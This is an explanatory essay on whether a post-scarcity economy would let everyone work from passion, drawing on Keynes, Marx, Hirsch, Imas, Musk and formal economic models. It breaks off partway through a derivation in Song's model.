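# Post-scarcity, automation and the claim that everyone would work from passion

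## What post-scarcity means and what the claim about work is

A post-scarcity economy is one in which machines make most goods so cheaply, and with so little human labour, that nobody has to work to live well. No such economy exists yet. Many people who expect one also claim that if nobody needed a wage, people would work only at what they love. Karl Marx, John Maynard Keynes and Elon Musk have each voiced some hope of this kind.

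Either claim could be true without the other. Law or habit could keep everyone in a rich society working, and a society of people who love their work could still be poor. According to the *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom, a philosopher, goes beyond post-scarcity and post-work societies in his book to consider a "post-instrumental" one, in which people would hardly need to do anything as a means to something else. The popular claim about passion doesn't go that far, since it still has people producing things that somebody needs.

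### Scarcity, cost and price

Economists call a resource scarce when using it for one purpose means giving up another use of it, whereas in everyday speech "scarce" means rare. *Principles of Macroeconomics*, by Grant, Rittenberg and Tregarthen, gives the example of a small parcel of land that can hold a house, a petrol station or a park. Whoever chooses one gives up the others. The opportunity cost of a choice is the best alternative given up, and it can be very different from the price. In another of the textbook's examples, a student pays $100,000 for four years of college and forgoes $120,000 in wages, so the degree costs $220,000 in total.

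Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, defined economics in terms of scarcity. An economic problem arises when people have several ends of differing importance, have limited time and means, and can put them to more than one use. Limited supply alone is not enough. Robbins gave the example of manna from heaven, which may have been in short supply, but which nobody could economise on if they couldn't trade it or save it for later.

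A free good, by contrast, is one that can be used for one purpose without leaving less for any other. Robbins's example was air. Grant and colleagues disagree, because people also release exhaust fumes into the air, which makes it worse to breathe. Air is therefore scarce even though nobody pays for it. Their own example of a free good is gravity, and they add that outer space probably was one too when people only looked at it. Satellite operators now compete for orbital slots because people found new uses for the same supply of space. Anyone forecasting abundance therefore has to forecast uses as well as supply.

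Many discussions of post-scarcity start from marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit of a good. This cost is substantial for a car but close to zero for a copy of a program. *AI and the Economy* (2026) forecasts that artificial intelligence will make the marginal cost of design, analysis and prediction very low, while land, energy, physical resources and human time stay limited.

A free phone app shows why those remaining limits matter. The user pays nothing, and one more download costs the developer almost nothing. But the app's servers use electricity that could have heated a house, and the user spends an evening on it that could have gone to a friend. Electricity and attention are scarce because they have other uses. The app is free because the developer covers the costs some other way, perhaps by selling advertisements, so its zero price doesn't show that it uses no scarce resources.

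A low production cost is also not enough to make a good abundant. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a basic resource that people can either consume directly or turn into the automated good. Song counts the automated good as abundant only if total spending on it (unit cost times quantity used) falls towards zero, which is a stricter test than a fall in unit cost. If the unit cost drops to a tenth and people use five times as much, production takes half the resources it did before. If they use twenty times as much, it takes double, leaving less for everything else. Song's numerical results come from simulations, so they don't show which case real economies will follow.

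### The weak sense and the strong sense

"Post-scarcity" can mean two very different conditions. In the strong sense, nobody has to ration any good or service by price, queue or rule. The economist Alec Nove described something close to this in *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983), mainly to reject it. There would be enough of everything, at zero price, to satisfy every reasonable person, so more of one thing would never mean less of another, and there would be no opportunity cost. Nove used water in Scotland as his example of such abundance. He thought a few products might become that abundant, but found it far-fetched that the world's whole output would do so within fifty years.

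*Abundance is Feasible*, a socialist reply to Nove, argues that the world has the resources to meet everybody's material needs without money. But it concedes that a site with a factory on it can't also be a playing field, so people would have to decide democratically how to use land. That is rationing by rule, so even this defence of a moneyless society doesn't claim post-scarcity in the strong sense for everything. Time is also scarce. Robbins pointed out that the day has only twenty-four hours, and any service that takes up another person's time has to go to somebody first.

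In the weak sense, everyone can easily have the necessities and many of the comforts of life with little human labour, though some goods stay scarce. Most writers on the subject mean this. Some technologists do speak as if scarcity itself were about to end, and *The End of Scarcity*, an essay from the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes them for it. The essay disputes only this strong sense and accepts that the real prices of lighting, calories, communication and computation have collapsed over the centuries. Proving that there will never be enough beachfront for everyone does not refute the weaker claim that everyone could have food, housing and medicine.

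The political theorist van der Veen (1984), in *From contribution to needs*, gave one version of the weak sense an exact test. An economy has "weak abundance" if it can pay everyone an unconditional grant that covers minimum needs, still attract enough labour to run all its equipment, and have something left to invest. Write *G* for the yearly cost of one person's minimum needs, *y* for income per person, and *l* for the hours of labour per person that the economy requires in a year. Let *d* be the size of grant, measured in hours of pay, at which people supply exactly those hours. The test is then:

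*G* / *y* < *d* / (*d* + *l*)

Suppose the economy needs 1,000 hours of work a year from the average person, and people will work that much as long as the grant is no more than 500 hours' pay. The limit is then 500/1,500, so minimum needs must cost less than a third of income per person. If machines cut the required hours to 250, the limit rises to at least 500/750, or two thirds, since people who would work 1,000 hours at that grant would surely work 250.

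Little of this test is purely technical. Better machines help an economy pass it by raising *y* and lowering *l*, but a more modest view of minimum needs also helps, as do more pleasant jobs, because people want less pay for doing them. Abundance therefore depends partly on people's willingness to work. Van der Veen derived the result for a stylised market-socialist economy in which a bigger grant relative to wages always reduces the supply of labour, and real people may respond less predictably.

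Weak post-scarcity also doesn't obviously need full automation, where machines do every production task, including building and repairing the machines. In *Revisiting the capitalist road to communism*, Van der Veen and Groot (2024) simulated an economy that raises a basic income until it comes close to average disposable income, at which point the distinction between paid work and free time loses its meaning. They found that a society could reach this point, where nobody has to work, while there was still work for humans to do. This result comes from a simulation, and its political conditions are demanding.

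### How much is enough

Needs are what a person must have to live a decent life, and wants are everything else a person might like. Much of the disagreement about post-scarcity is about this distinction.

The standard textbook *Principles of Economics*, from OpenStax, defines scarcity as human wants exceeding what is available. If wants grow without limit, scarcity in that sense can never end, however much machines produce. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky objected to assuming insatiable wants in *The good life after work* (Social Europe, 2019), writing that on this assumption abundance never arrives, even in a world able to feed, clothe and house everyone. He preferred an older distinction between the needs of the body, which no one can argue away, and the needs of the imagination, which advertisers can expand.

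The investor Albert Wenger draws a similar line on his blog, Continuations. He uses "sufficiency" to mean having enough of something to meet human needs, even if people haven't yet worked out how to meet them, and "abundance" to mean meeting both needs and wants, which he considers much harder. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026), a formal study of rules for giving everyone enough, likewise states that achieving this would not require an end to scarcity. Abundance could also come about without machines. Robbins imagined creatures with ends so limited that every good would be free to them.

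The argument over post-scarcity depends on what counts as enough. If enough means food, sound housing and basic medicine, the question is largely how much is produced and who receives it. If it means whatever the neighbours have, the target rises as fast as output. Nove and his socialist critic were partly arguing about different standards. Nove doubted that people could take whatever they reasonably wanted from the public stores, and his critic replied with evidence about feeding, clothing and sheltering the world.

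In van der Veen's model, a democratic society decides where to set the minimum, so the boundary can move, and voters in a richer society may well set it higher. *In Defence of Abundance* (Van Parijs, 1992) calls abundance a "notoriously elusive notion" but argues that, suitably defined, it becomes more relevant as awareness of limited resources grows.

### What counts as working from passion

Passion-driven work is productive activity that a person would choose for its own sake, without needing the pay. It must be productive, which distinguishes it from leisure. Leisure can be as absorbing as any job but need not produce anything for anyone.

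The line between work and other activities is hard to draw. Van Parijs (1995) asked in *Real Freedom for All* whether cleaning shoes counts as work when they belong to one's clients, one's children, oneself or one's doll. In a similar example from Robbins, Robinson Crusoe talks to his parrot on the island to pass the time and later, back home, does it on stage for a living. A workable rule is that an activity is productive if someone else gets something useful out of it. Under this rule, cleaning clients' or children's shoes is productive, cleaning a doll's is not, and cleaning one's own is a hard case.

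Volunteering and passion-driven work overlap, but a volunteer may also work from duty, for company or to fill a gap in a CV. Someone who dreads every shift at the food bank and goes anyway is doing useful and admirable work, but not from passion. Paid work can be passion-driven too, as it is for a novelist who earns royalties but would write without them.

Liking one's job is also not enough to show that one would work from passion. A nurse may enjoy nursing and still drop to two days a week, or stop altogether, if the same income came without working. The claim concerns what people would do in that situation, and for how many hours, so a survey in which most workers say they are satisfied can't settle it. However, the claim does not predict idleness. Skidelsky observed that the writers who looked forward to machines freeing people from labour were themselves workaholics, and objected only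 to working for hire.

People who work from passion may not care whether anyone wants the result. Kandiyali (2023), in *What makes communism possible?*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's reading of Marx, in which limitless abundance lets people produce as they please without considering demand. Kandiyali finds this picture both unattractive and implausible, and proposes another in which people fulfil themselves by providing what others need. Being needed would then be part of the work's attraction, which gives at least some reason to expect the work people love to match the work others need done. Under Cohen's reading, only luck would produce that match.

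### The claim in five steps

The popular claim runs together five steps:

1. Machines can make the goods.
2. The goods reach everyone.
3. People freed from need choose productive work they love.
4. That work, with the machines, covers what society needs.
5. The arrangement lasts.

The full claim is true only if all of these steps hold, and each can fail even when the earlier ones hold. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the full claim would have about a one in three chance of being true.

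The failures would not be equally serious. If people freed from need mostly watch television while machines do all the necessary work, some will find that sad, but nobody will go hungry. If the goods don't reach everyone, people may go hungry even though enough is produced. If the arrangement works for forty years and then breaks down, the harm could be even worse, because by then everyone will depend on it. The steps also affect each other. As machines take over more of the necessary tasks, fewer depend on people doing them from passion, and under full automation none would.

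The four main objections concern other assumptions, so a critic can raise all of them and still accept that many people would choose productive work if they were free to. One objection is that scarcity would move elsewhere. Machines may not be able to make all the goods, since people may come to want things that machines can't multiply, including goods whose value, as Imas argues in *What will be scarce?*, depends on the people involved. The objection from ownership is that the goods may not reach everyone, because whoever owns the machines and the land can set the terms of access. The objection from necessary work is that passion and machines together may not cover what society needs. For example, plenty of people may be willing to garden but too few to unblock sewers. The objection from lost skills is that the arrangement may not last, because people who leave a task to machines for long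 enough may no longer be able to do it when the machines stop.

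## The case that automation would free everyone to work from passion

Karl Marx set out much of the case in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks from the 1850s. He expected large-scale industry to depend less and less on hours of labour and more and more on scientific knowledge built into machines. Workers would supervise production instead of doing it themselves. The labour a society needs would shrink to a minimum, and everyone could spend the time saved on art, science and their own development. Marx quoted the claim, from an 1821 pamphlet, that a nation is truly wealthy when its people work six hours a day instead of twelve.

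Marx did not expect machines alone to give everyone more free time. An employer whose new machines halve the labour in each product could send workers home at noon, but can earn more by keeping them all day and selling twice as much. In Marx's terms, capital creates free time and then turns it into surplus labour, which is work beyond what the workers' own upkeep requires. He concluded that free time would grow for everyone only once the workers controlled that surplus. He also rejected the French socialist Charles Fourier's hope that work would become play, though he wrote that people with more free time would return to production more knowledgeable and more capable.

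The idea that people would work from passion appears in Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, written in 1875. In the first phase of communism, workers receive certificates for the hours they put in and exchange them for goods that took as many hours to make. In a later phase, labour has become "life's prime want" and people receive goods according to their needs. Marx thought a society could distribute goods by need only after people wanted to work, productive power had grown greatly, and the division of labour no longer tied each person to a narrow task. The popular claim reverses this order, so that people get the goods first and then find that they want to work. Marx said little about how labour would become a want, apart from expecting better and more varied work.

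### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He imagined that people would then work three-hour shifts, or fifteen hours a week.

Keynes's forecast of living standards relies on compound growth. He supposed that the world's capital equipment might grow by 2% a year, which would multiply it a little over seven times in a century. He also thought that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year, which would multiply it at least 2.7 times. He didn't combine the two in a formula, but his forecast that living standards would rise between fourfold and eightfold in a century was not extravagant, since it requires annual growth of 1.4% to 2.1%.

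A fifteen-hour week would require much faster productivity growth than the rise in output alone, because workers would have to produce more in fewer hours. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts the British working week in 1931 at about 48 hours, averaged over the year. To produce four times as much in a 15-hour week, workers would have to produce nearly 13 times as much per hour. To produce eight times as much, they would need about a 26-fold increase. That would require productivity growth of 2.6% to 3.3% a year for a century, which Keynes did not calculate in his essay.

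Actual growth was slower. American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). Full-time American workers averaged 47 hours a week in 1930, by the figures in Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015). An American working fifteen hours a week in 2007 would have produced only about twice as much as a full-time worker in 1930. At that rate of progress, people could not have had both the fifteen-hour week and the rise in living standards that Keynes forecast, however little they cared about buying things.

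Keynes also looked ahead to the age of leisure "with dread", because people had trained for so long to strive and not to enjoy. He thought the rich of his own day who had an independent income and no duties had mostly failed disastrously at filling their time. The fifteen-hour week was partly a way to share out the remaining work and partly a response to his expectation that everybody would need some work to be contented. But he believed people would get better at leisure with practice. He also thought it would stay reasonable to work for other people's material benefit after it had stopped being reasonable to work for one's own, which comes close to the modern claim about passion.

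### What happened to incomes and hours

In his forecast, Keynes assumed no important wars and no important rise in population. Both occurred, but incomes still grew. British output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, according to Crafts. Friedman found the United States on course for an eightfold increase by 2029. Avenir Suisse, a Swiss think tank, puts Swiss income per person at about six times its 1930 level.

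Working hours fell much less. A fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year. *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table that the Japanese labour institute JILPT compiled from OECD data, gives 1,331 hours for Germany in 2024, 1,512 for Britain and 1,796 for the United States. Countries measure hours differently, so their ranking is unreliable, but every country in the table is far above 780.

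Much of the decline also happened long ago. FRED's *Average Annual Hours Worked by Persons Engaged for United Kingdom* shows that hours fell from 2,023 in 1950 to 1,619 in 1985, but only to 1,523 by 2023. In the United States, Friedman reports that the average week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, and then stopped falling. It was 38.5 in 2012.

These averages cover only people with jobs, and far more women have paid jobs now than in 1930. In *How Much Does the World Work?*, Gethin and Saez (2026) included people without jobs, using labour surveys from 160 countries. Americans aged 20 to 59 averaged about 30 hours of work a week in 1900 and average about the same today. Men's hours fell, and women's hours in paid jobs rose by roughly as much. The count leaves out cooking, cleaning and childcare at home, so it doesn't show that people's total workload stayed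 the same.

Keynes's forecast looks better when measured over a whole lifetime. Crafts calculated that a British man aged 20 in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5% of his remaining waking hours in paid work. By 2011 the figure was 22.8%. The time left for leisure and housework had risen by 58%, which Crafts thinks is more than Keynes would have expected, mainly because nobody in 1930 foresaw how long people would live after retiring. Leisure alone rose by about 42%, though this estimate relies on an educated guess about how much housework men did in 1931. Avenir Suisse reaches a similar result for Swiss men, whose average working week over a lifetime has fallen from more than 40 hours to about 20 for a university student today.

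More than two thirds of the British gain came in retirement. Economic growth has therefore freed many people from earning a living, but most of them are old, and some are too ill to do much with the time.

### Why people kept working

When wages rise, people can afford more time off, but each hour off also costs them more in lost pay. Keynes implicitly assumed that the first effect would far outweigh the second. Economists have offered several reasons why it didn't.

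Friedman's main explanation is inequality. Average American income grew as Keynes expected, but typical income did not. Median family income grew by 2.8% a year after inflation from 1947 to 1973, and by only 0.3% a year from then until 2012. The working week stopped shrinking at about the same time as typical incomes stopped growing quickly. Friedman's explanation fits this timing well, but it also suggests that people whose incomes kept rising would work shorter hours, and Crafts's figures for Britain suggest the opposite. Early in the twentieth century, the best-educated men there had the most leisure. In 2014, highly educated men worked more than they had forty years earlier, and slightly more than men with little education.

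Another explanation is that jobs improved. The economist Robert Gordon classed 47% of American jobs in 1910 as "disagreeable", meaning farming, blue-collar labour and domestic service. According to The Roots of Progress, which reports his figures, the share had fallen to 3% by 2009. People have less reason to cut their hours when their work is less disagreeable. Friedman accepts this as part of the explanation, but points out that workers were leaving farms and factory floors long before the 1970s, when the American working week abruptly stopped getting shorter.

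People also found new things to want, and some of these became hard to do without. Friedman gives the telephone and the car as examples. A telephone was a luxury when few people had one, but once nearly everyone did, a household without one was cut off. Once builders had laid out cities for drivers, people who lived there needed cars. Crafts notes that longer retirement had a similar effect, because people had to work more in middle age to pay for it.

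Gethin and Saez put more weight on policy. Across countries, income explains only a small part of the variation in working hours. Teenagers work less where more of them attend school, and older people work less where public pensions cover more of them. Once the researchers took schooling and pensions into account, national income no longer predicted the hours of either group. For adults in between, limits on working time and wider coverage by formal contracts seem to matter most. These are correlations, and countries whose voters want shorter hours may be more likely to pass such laws. Still, the findings give some support to Marx's view that productivity doesn't shorten the working day by itself.

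A defender of the passion claim can accept nearly all of this. Most people in these statistics needed their wages, or at least needed them to live as their neighbours did. Their long hours show that growth alone did not free them from having to earn a living, but do not show what they would have done if it had.

### The same hope on the left and the right

The American anarchist Murray Bookchin argued in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971) that technology had made it possible to abolish toil. Rulers had long justified their power by the need to organise scarce goods and hard labour, and he thought this justification no longer held. He wanted small self-governing communities in which machines did the heavy and repetitive work and people could keep the craft work for themselves.

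In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British journalist Aaron Bastani expected solar power, automation, gene editing and asteroid mining to make energy, labour and materials extremely cheap. The state would provide free housing, transport, health care and education, and the line between work and leisure would blur. Others on the left, such as the historian Aaron Benanav, rely less on machines. Benanav thinks people could reach post-scarcity by sharing out the necessary work.

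John Tamny, an American free-market writer, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite side in *The End of Work*. According to a review in City Journal, he welcomes robots because they make the economy richer, and a richer economy has room for more kinds of jobs. Someone who loves animals, exercise or wine might once have taken a dull job to pay the bills, but can now earn a living as an animal-care specialist, personal trainer or sommelier. Tamny thinks people who seem lazy are mostly bored and in the wrong job, and that laziness declines as prosperity grows. He wants the government not to interfere. The reviewer compares him to the socialist Michael Harrington, who also hoped for an economy in which work expressed each person's interests and talents.

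These writers agree about human nature but disagree about pay. Tamny's sommelier still has to find customers, which gives her some assurance that other people value her work but also means that they must be willing to pay for it. The reviewer asks what will happen to the many people who have a passion but lack the skill, given how few writers, athletes and musicians make a living from their work. In Bastani's society, a mediocre musician would be housed and fed anyway, though he would have no ticket sales to help him judge whether anyone wanted to hear him. Tamny's version is a weaker test of the claim, because his sommelier may still need the money.

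### *Star Trek* and the Culture

Many people know this future from fiction. In *Star Trek*, replicators make meals and objects on demand, and twenty-fourth-century humans have given up money. Captain Picard explains in the film *First Contact* (1996) that people now work to better themselves and the rest of humanity. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, superintelligent machines called Minds run a civilisation whose citizens can have almost anything they want. One character in *Use of Weapons* (1990), who normally studies alien religions, sometimes wipes tables because he finds it satisfying.

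The two settings differ in how much they need people to work. A starship in *Star Trek* has a human crew and could not run for long if nobody wanted to be an engineer. The Culture would carry on much as before if all its humans stopped working for a year. Banks therefore has to assume much less about human motivation than the writers of *Star Trek* do, but much more about machines. Neither setting is evidence about how people would behave. Authors who need a plot tend to write about explorers and secret agents and leave out people who stay at home watching television.

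### Musk's forecasts

Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, reports that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has called the Culture novels his best picture of the future. His predictions have become bolder over time. In May 2024 he told a technology conference in Paris that probably nobody would have a job in a "benign scenario", which he thought about 80% likely. Pringle (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become 'kinda like a hobby'*, reported that Musk expected a "universal high income" and said that anyone who wanted a job could do one as a hobby.

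At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, Musk predicted that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. Fortune quoted him comparing it to growing vegetables, which some people do because they enjoy it, even though they could buy them in a shop. By July 2026 he was telling *The Economist* that money would be irrelevant by 2036 and that falling prices would be the main economic problem of the period. Lichtenberg reports in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026) that the investor Vinod Khosla agreed, but "only if the politics permits".

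Musk argues that people want money only for the goods and services it buys. He expects robots and AI to produce more of both than anyone could consume, so nobody will need money to get them. On a podcast in 2025 he described money as "a database for labor allocation". On this view, wages direct people to the tasks that need doing, so they would serve no purpose if machines did every task.

The argument covers only one function of money. Prices also determine who gets things that robots can't make more of, and Royle asks who would get the larger house in the better location. Falling prices and a high income for everyone would amount to post-scarcity in the weak sense. Money would become irrelevant only under something close to post-scarcity in the strong sense, and Musk gives no argument for moving from one to the other. The two forecasts could describe successive stages, since an income is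 of little use once money has no purpose, but he hasn't explained how the first would lead to the second.

Musk has also given no details of how a universal high income would work, including who would pay for it and who would own the robots. Economists who spoke to Fortune doubted his timetable, partly because robots are still expensive. He has a financial interest in the forecast because he wants Tesla's humanoid robots to make up 80% of the company's value.

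Musk claims less about passion than people often say he does. In his comparison, *some* people grow vegetables, and nobody goes hungry if they stop, because the shops are full. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply that everyone would take up productive work. Musk has also wondered whether life would have meaning if machines could do everything better than people can.

### Why people might choose productive work

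The best arguments for the passion step do not depend on any of these forecasts. One is that drudgery crowds out people's interests. Someone who comes home exhausted from a job they dislike may spend the evening in front of a screen and seem to have no interests. After a few months of rest, they might behave differently. It is therefore a mistake to predict what people would do if they didn't have to work from how they spend their evenings now.

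People with absorbing jobs often work more than they seem to need to. When reporters from the American radio programme *Planet Money* checked Keynes's prediction in 2015, they found a psychotherapist and a professor who claimed to work between 50 and 100 hours a week. The long hours of educated British men fit this pattern. But such people also tend to earn more, so they lose more pay by taking time off, and it is unclear from their hours how much of their effort comes from interest and how much from pay.

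Unpaid work is better evidence because pay is not the motive. Volunteers write and correct Wikipedia, and programmers give away software that large companies rely on. Volunteers also crew most of Britain's lifeboats, going out at night in bad weather. These examples refute the idea that people do difficult and useful things only for money, but they do not show that passion, rather than duty, is the usual motive. Most volunteers also give a few hours a week and live on other income, so it is unclear how much they would do with the whole week free.

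The third argument is that financial need distorts people's choice of occupation. Someone with rent due next week takes the job that is available and can't spend three years learning to be a cabinetmaker. Matthew Weiner, one of Tamny's examples of persistence, worked for seven years on the pilot of *Mad Men*, but few people can wait that long for a project to pay. If everyone had a secure income, more people could train, take risks and leave jobs that don't suit them, and some who now look lazy might just be in the wrong job.

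It is hard to deny that the need for money keeps some people from work they would love, but it may also lead others to such work. Some people take a job only for the money and come to love it, and without the need they would never have tried it. One can look at people who no longer need the pay, such as lottery winners, to see which effect is larger.

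## The view that scarcity would move to other goods

Even if machines made clothes, phones, furniture and meals for almost nothing, people could still be short of other things, most plainly land. Robots can build thousands of houses, but a hill above the sea has room for only a few. Builders can add floors or reclaim land from the water, but good locations are harder to add, because a flat near the centre of a great city is valuable because of what is around it.

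Attention is scarce too. A machine that writes a novel every minute doesn't give people more time to read. Someone who finishes a book a week will read about 2,600 in fifty years, however many are available. Status is scarce because only a tenth of the population can be in the top tenth of anything. Human company is scarce because each person has limited hours to give, and a robot can't provide it to a lonely person who wants it, however well the robot behaves.

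Critics who raise this objection expect people to compete for goods that remain scarce once everything else is cheap. If they are right, post-scarcity in the strong sense will never arrive. The objection threatens post-scarcity in the weak sense only if people compete for something they need, and it threatens the claim that everyone would work from passion only if the competition keeps them working for pay.

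### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch made the classic version of the argument in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In what he called the material economy, producers can keep raising output per hour of labour without making the product worse. The positional economy covers whatever is "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or gets worse as more people use it. Hirsch thought growth would satisfy people's material needs and then disappoint them, because they would turn to things that growth could not make more plentiful.

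A positional good is one that people value partly because others do not have it, such as a top rank or the best site. Hirsch coined the term, but his concept was wider. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs it as any scarce good whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Some of these goods are scarce for physical reasons, such as paintings by dead masters. A status symbol loses its value when everyone has one, and an undiscovered holiday spot loses the appeal of being undiscovered when crowds arrive, though it may stay just as beautiful.

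Under the wider concept, scarcity is harder to escape. People could end the scarcity that comes from comparison if they stopped caring about rank, but a thousand people who each want a quiet swim can't all have the same small beach to themselves, even if none of them wants to impress anybody.

Hirsch described what happens when too many people want a good in fixed supply. If nothing limits access, the good gets crowded, as when families move to a suburb to be near the countryside and the next suburb cuts them off from it. If owners can sell the good, the richest bidders get it, as with land for holiday homes. For leadership jobs, employers raise their requirements. As more applicants take degrees, employers ask for higher ones, and people spend extra years studying for the jobs their parents got without them. *Progress on Tiptoe*, a 1977 review of Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* in The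 Harvard Crimson, compares the problem to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone has to.

Hirsch's son Donald revisited the argument 25 years later, in reflections that appear in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*. He noted that couples with two good salaries in London often didn't feel privileged, because they were competing with each other for well-placed houses, road space and nannies. He also described how the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put all its course materials online for free, while stressing that this was not the same as an MIT education. MIT could share the materials with any number of people but admit only a limited number of students.

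Better machines would still shorten the list of scarce goods. In 1958 the economist Roy Harrod gave examples of wealth that only a minority could ever enjoy, and Hirsch built on his distinction. According to Tyssedal, the examples included living in the choicest part of New York and having mansions and private parks that need a large staff. Robots could do the staff's work, but the choicest part of New York would still not have room for everyone.

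Hirsch's pessimism is easier to dispute than his distinction between material and positional goods. As Gershuny argued in *Standing on each other's shoulders?* (1978), growth does more than push up the prices of positional goods. A family that gains vaccines, a washing machine and a warm house is better off even if it never gets a sea view. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, likewise accepts that some goods have an inherently limited supply but finds Hirsch needlessly gloomy about it. People can also ease the limits over time by building new roads and restoring wild land.

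### Imas and the relational sector

Imas, a professor of economics at the University of Chicago, expects spending to move to the relational sector if machines can make nearly everything else. This sector consists of goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them, including handmade furniture, live music, teaching, nursing, therapy and childcare. He published this view in April 2026, shortly before Google DeepMind appointed him "Director of AGI Economics", according to The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do more or less any task a human can.)

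On this view, as automation makes goods cheaper, the same income buys more. People spend the gain on things they want more of as they get richer, rather than on ten times as many meals or shirts. If many of those things belong to the relational sector, money and jobs move there. The shift then reinforces itself, because an hour of a teacher's time doesn't get cheaper the way a machine-made table does. Teaching therefore becomes relatively expensive and takes a larger share of spending, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

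Suppose a household spends £80 a week on goods and £20 on music lessons and a childminder. Prices then fall until the same goods cost £20. If the household spends £10 of the saving on more goods and £50 on more lessons and childcare, the share of its spending that pays for people's work rises from 20% to 70%, even though it buys more goods than before. This assumes the household still has £100 a week to spend, which may depend on who owns the machines.

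Imas's main precedent is farming. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do, although Americans eat more. Food became cheap, people spent a smaller share of their income on it, and workers moved to factories and then to services. He also cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that over 75% of such shifts between sectors come from income effects, meaning that people want different things as they get richer, and the rest from changes in relative prices.

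The shift from farm work to services is good evidence that people want other things once a need is met, but weaker evidence that human workers will provide them. When farm workers left the land, machines could not run an office or teach a class, so anyone who wanted more services had to hire somebody. That precedent can't show what people will choose as they grow richer when a machine offers the same service for less.

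Imas's evidence for this comes from experiments. He and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that some others couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and the people who missed out were chosen at random, so their exclusion wasn't a sign of the product's quality. In work with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints after reading different accounts of how much AI had contributed to them. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. The participants seem to have assumed that more of the AI's work could always be made. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Imas described the result for AI prints as "no difference" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

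These experiments suggest that people like having what others can't have, and that they also value the human behind a thing. The second preference matters much more for employment, since human work is only one way to satisfy the first. A beach house could also satisfy it, and even the AI-made print gained some value from being unique. But art prints are a special case, and exclusivity can't explain the demand for nurses, since patients don't value a nurse more when other patients have none.

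Imas also points to the coffee chain Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas. In American survey data from 2022, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. Both observations fit his view, but most restaurants and schools still need human staff, so the survey can't distinguish a taste for human service from a taste for good food and good teaching.

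### What people could still do if machines did everything better

More generally, the economist Daniel Susskind identifies three limits on automation that might leave some work for people even if machines were better at every useful task.

The first limit is comparative advantage, which he illustrates by imagining that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave knitting to others, because each hour he spent on it would be an hour away from football. Similarly, it could be efficient to use machines where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. But this does not guarantee a living wage. If a robot does in one hour the work that takes a barber ten, and an hour of the robot's time costs £1, customers who care only about the haircut will pay the barber at most 10p an hour.

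The second limit is that people sometimes prefer a human. Computers have been far better than people at chess for years, yet the game is more popular than ever because spectators want to see what a human can do. A dying patient may want someone who can feel for them as well as someone who knows the right dose. These preferences can change, however. A patient who prefers a human doctor today might choose a machine if it made far fewer mistakes.

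The third limit is moral. Many people believe that a human should decide whether to imprison someone or fire a weapon, even if a machine would decide more accurately. Susskind thinks this limit would hold only for people who care about how a decision is made regardless of its results. People who also care about results would be increasingly tempted to hand the decision to a machine. Either way, the limit would preserve only so many jobs, because a society needs a limited number of judges.

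Alfano and Maffettone (2025), in *A world without work?*, take the preference argument to its extreme by imagining that every household has a machine that produces any good, and most services, for free. Expensive trainers would no longer impress anybody, since everyone could have the same pair. People who still cared about status would therefore want things that require human time, which the machine could not supply. To get other people's time, they would have to offer something in return, and almost the only thing worth offering would be their own time, so work, money and labour markets would all survive. The argument assumes that people would keep competing through what they consume, and Alfano and Maffettone concede that it would fail if the machine could also copy human beings.

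### When cheap goods make scarce goods dearer

All these arguments rest on the assumption that cheap machine-made goods leave people with more to spend on everything else. Song's model of an automated good, land and a basic resource shows when this is true.

Let *M* be the total amount of the basic resource, and measure all prices in units of it. Each unit of the automated good takes *q* units of the resource to make, so making *X* units uses *qX*. Let *S* be the amount of land and *p* the rent per unit, so total rent is *pS*. People's tastes give weight β to land and weight γ to the basic resource.

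Each person divides their spending so that the last unit spent on land brings as much satisfaction as the last unit spent on the basic resource. In the model, satisfaction from each good rises with the logarithm of the amount, so an extra bit adds less the more a person already has. For someone with *s* units of land and *z* of the resource, the last unit spent on land adds β/(*ps*) to satisfaction, and the last unit spent on the resource adds γ/*z*. These are equal when *ps* = (β/γ)*z*, so everyone's spending on land is the same multiple of their spending on the basic resource.

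Adding up over the whole population, total rent is β/γ times all the basic resource that people consume directly. That amount is whatever remains after production of the automated good, or *M* − *qX*. So:

*pS* = (β/γ)(*M* − *qX*)

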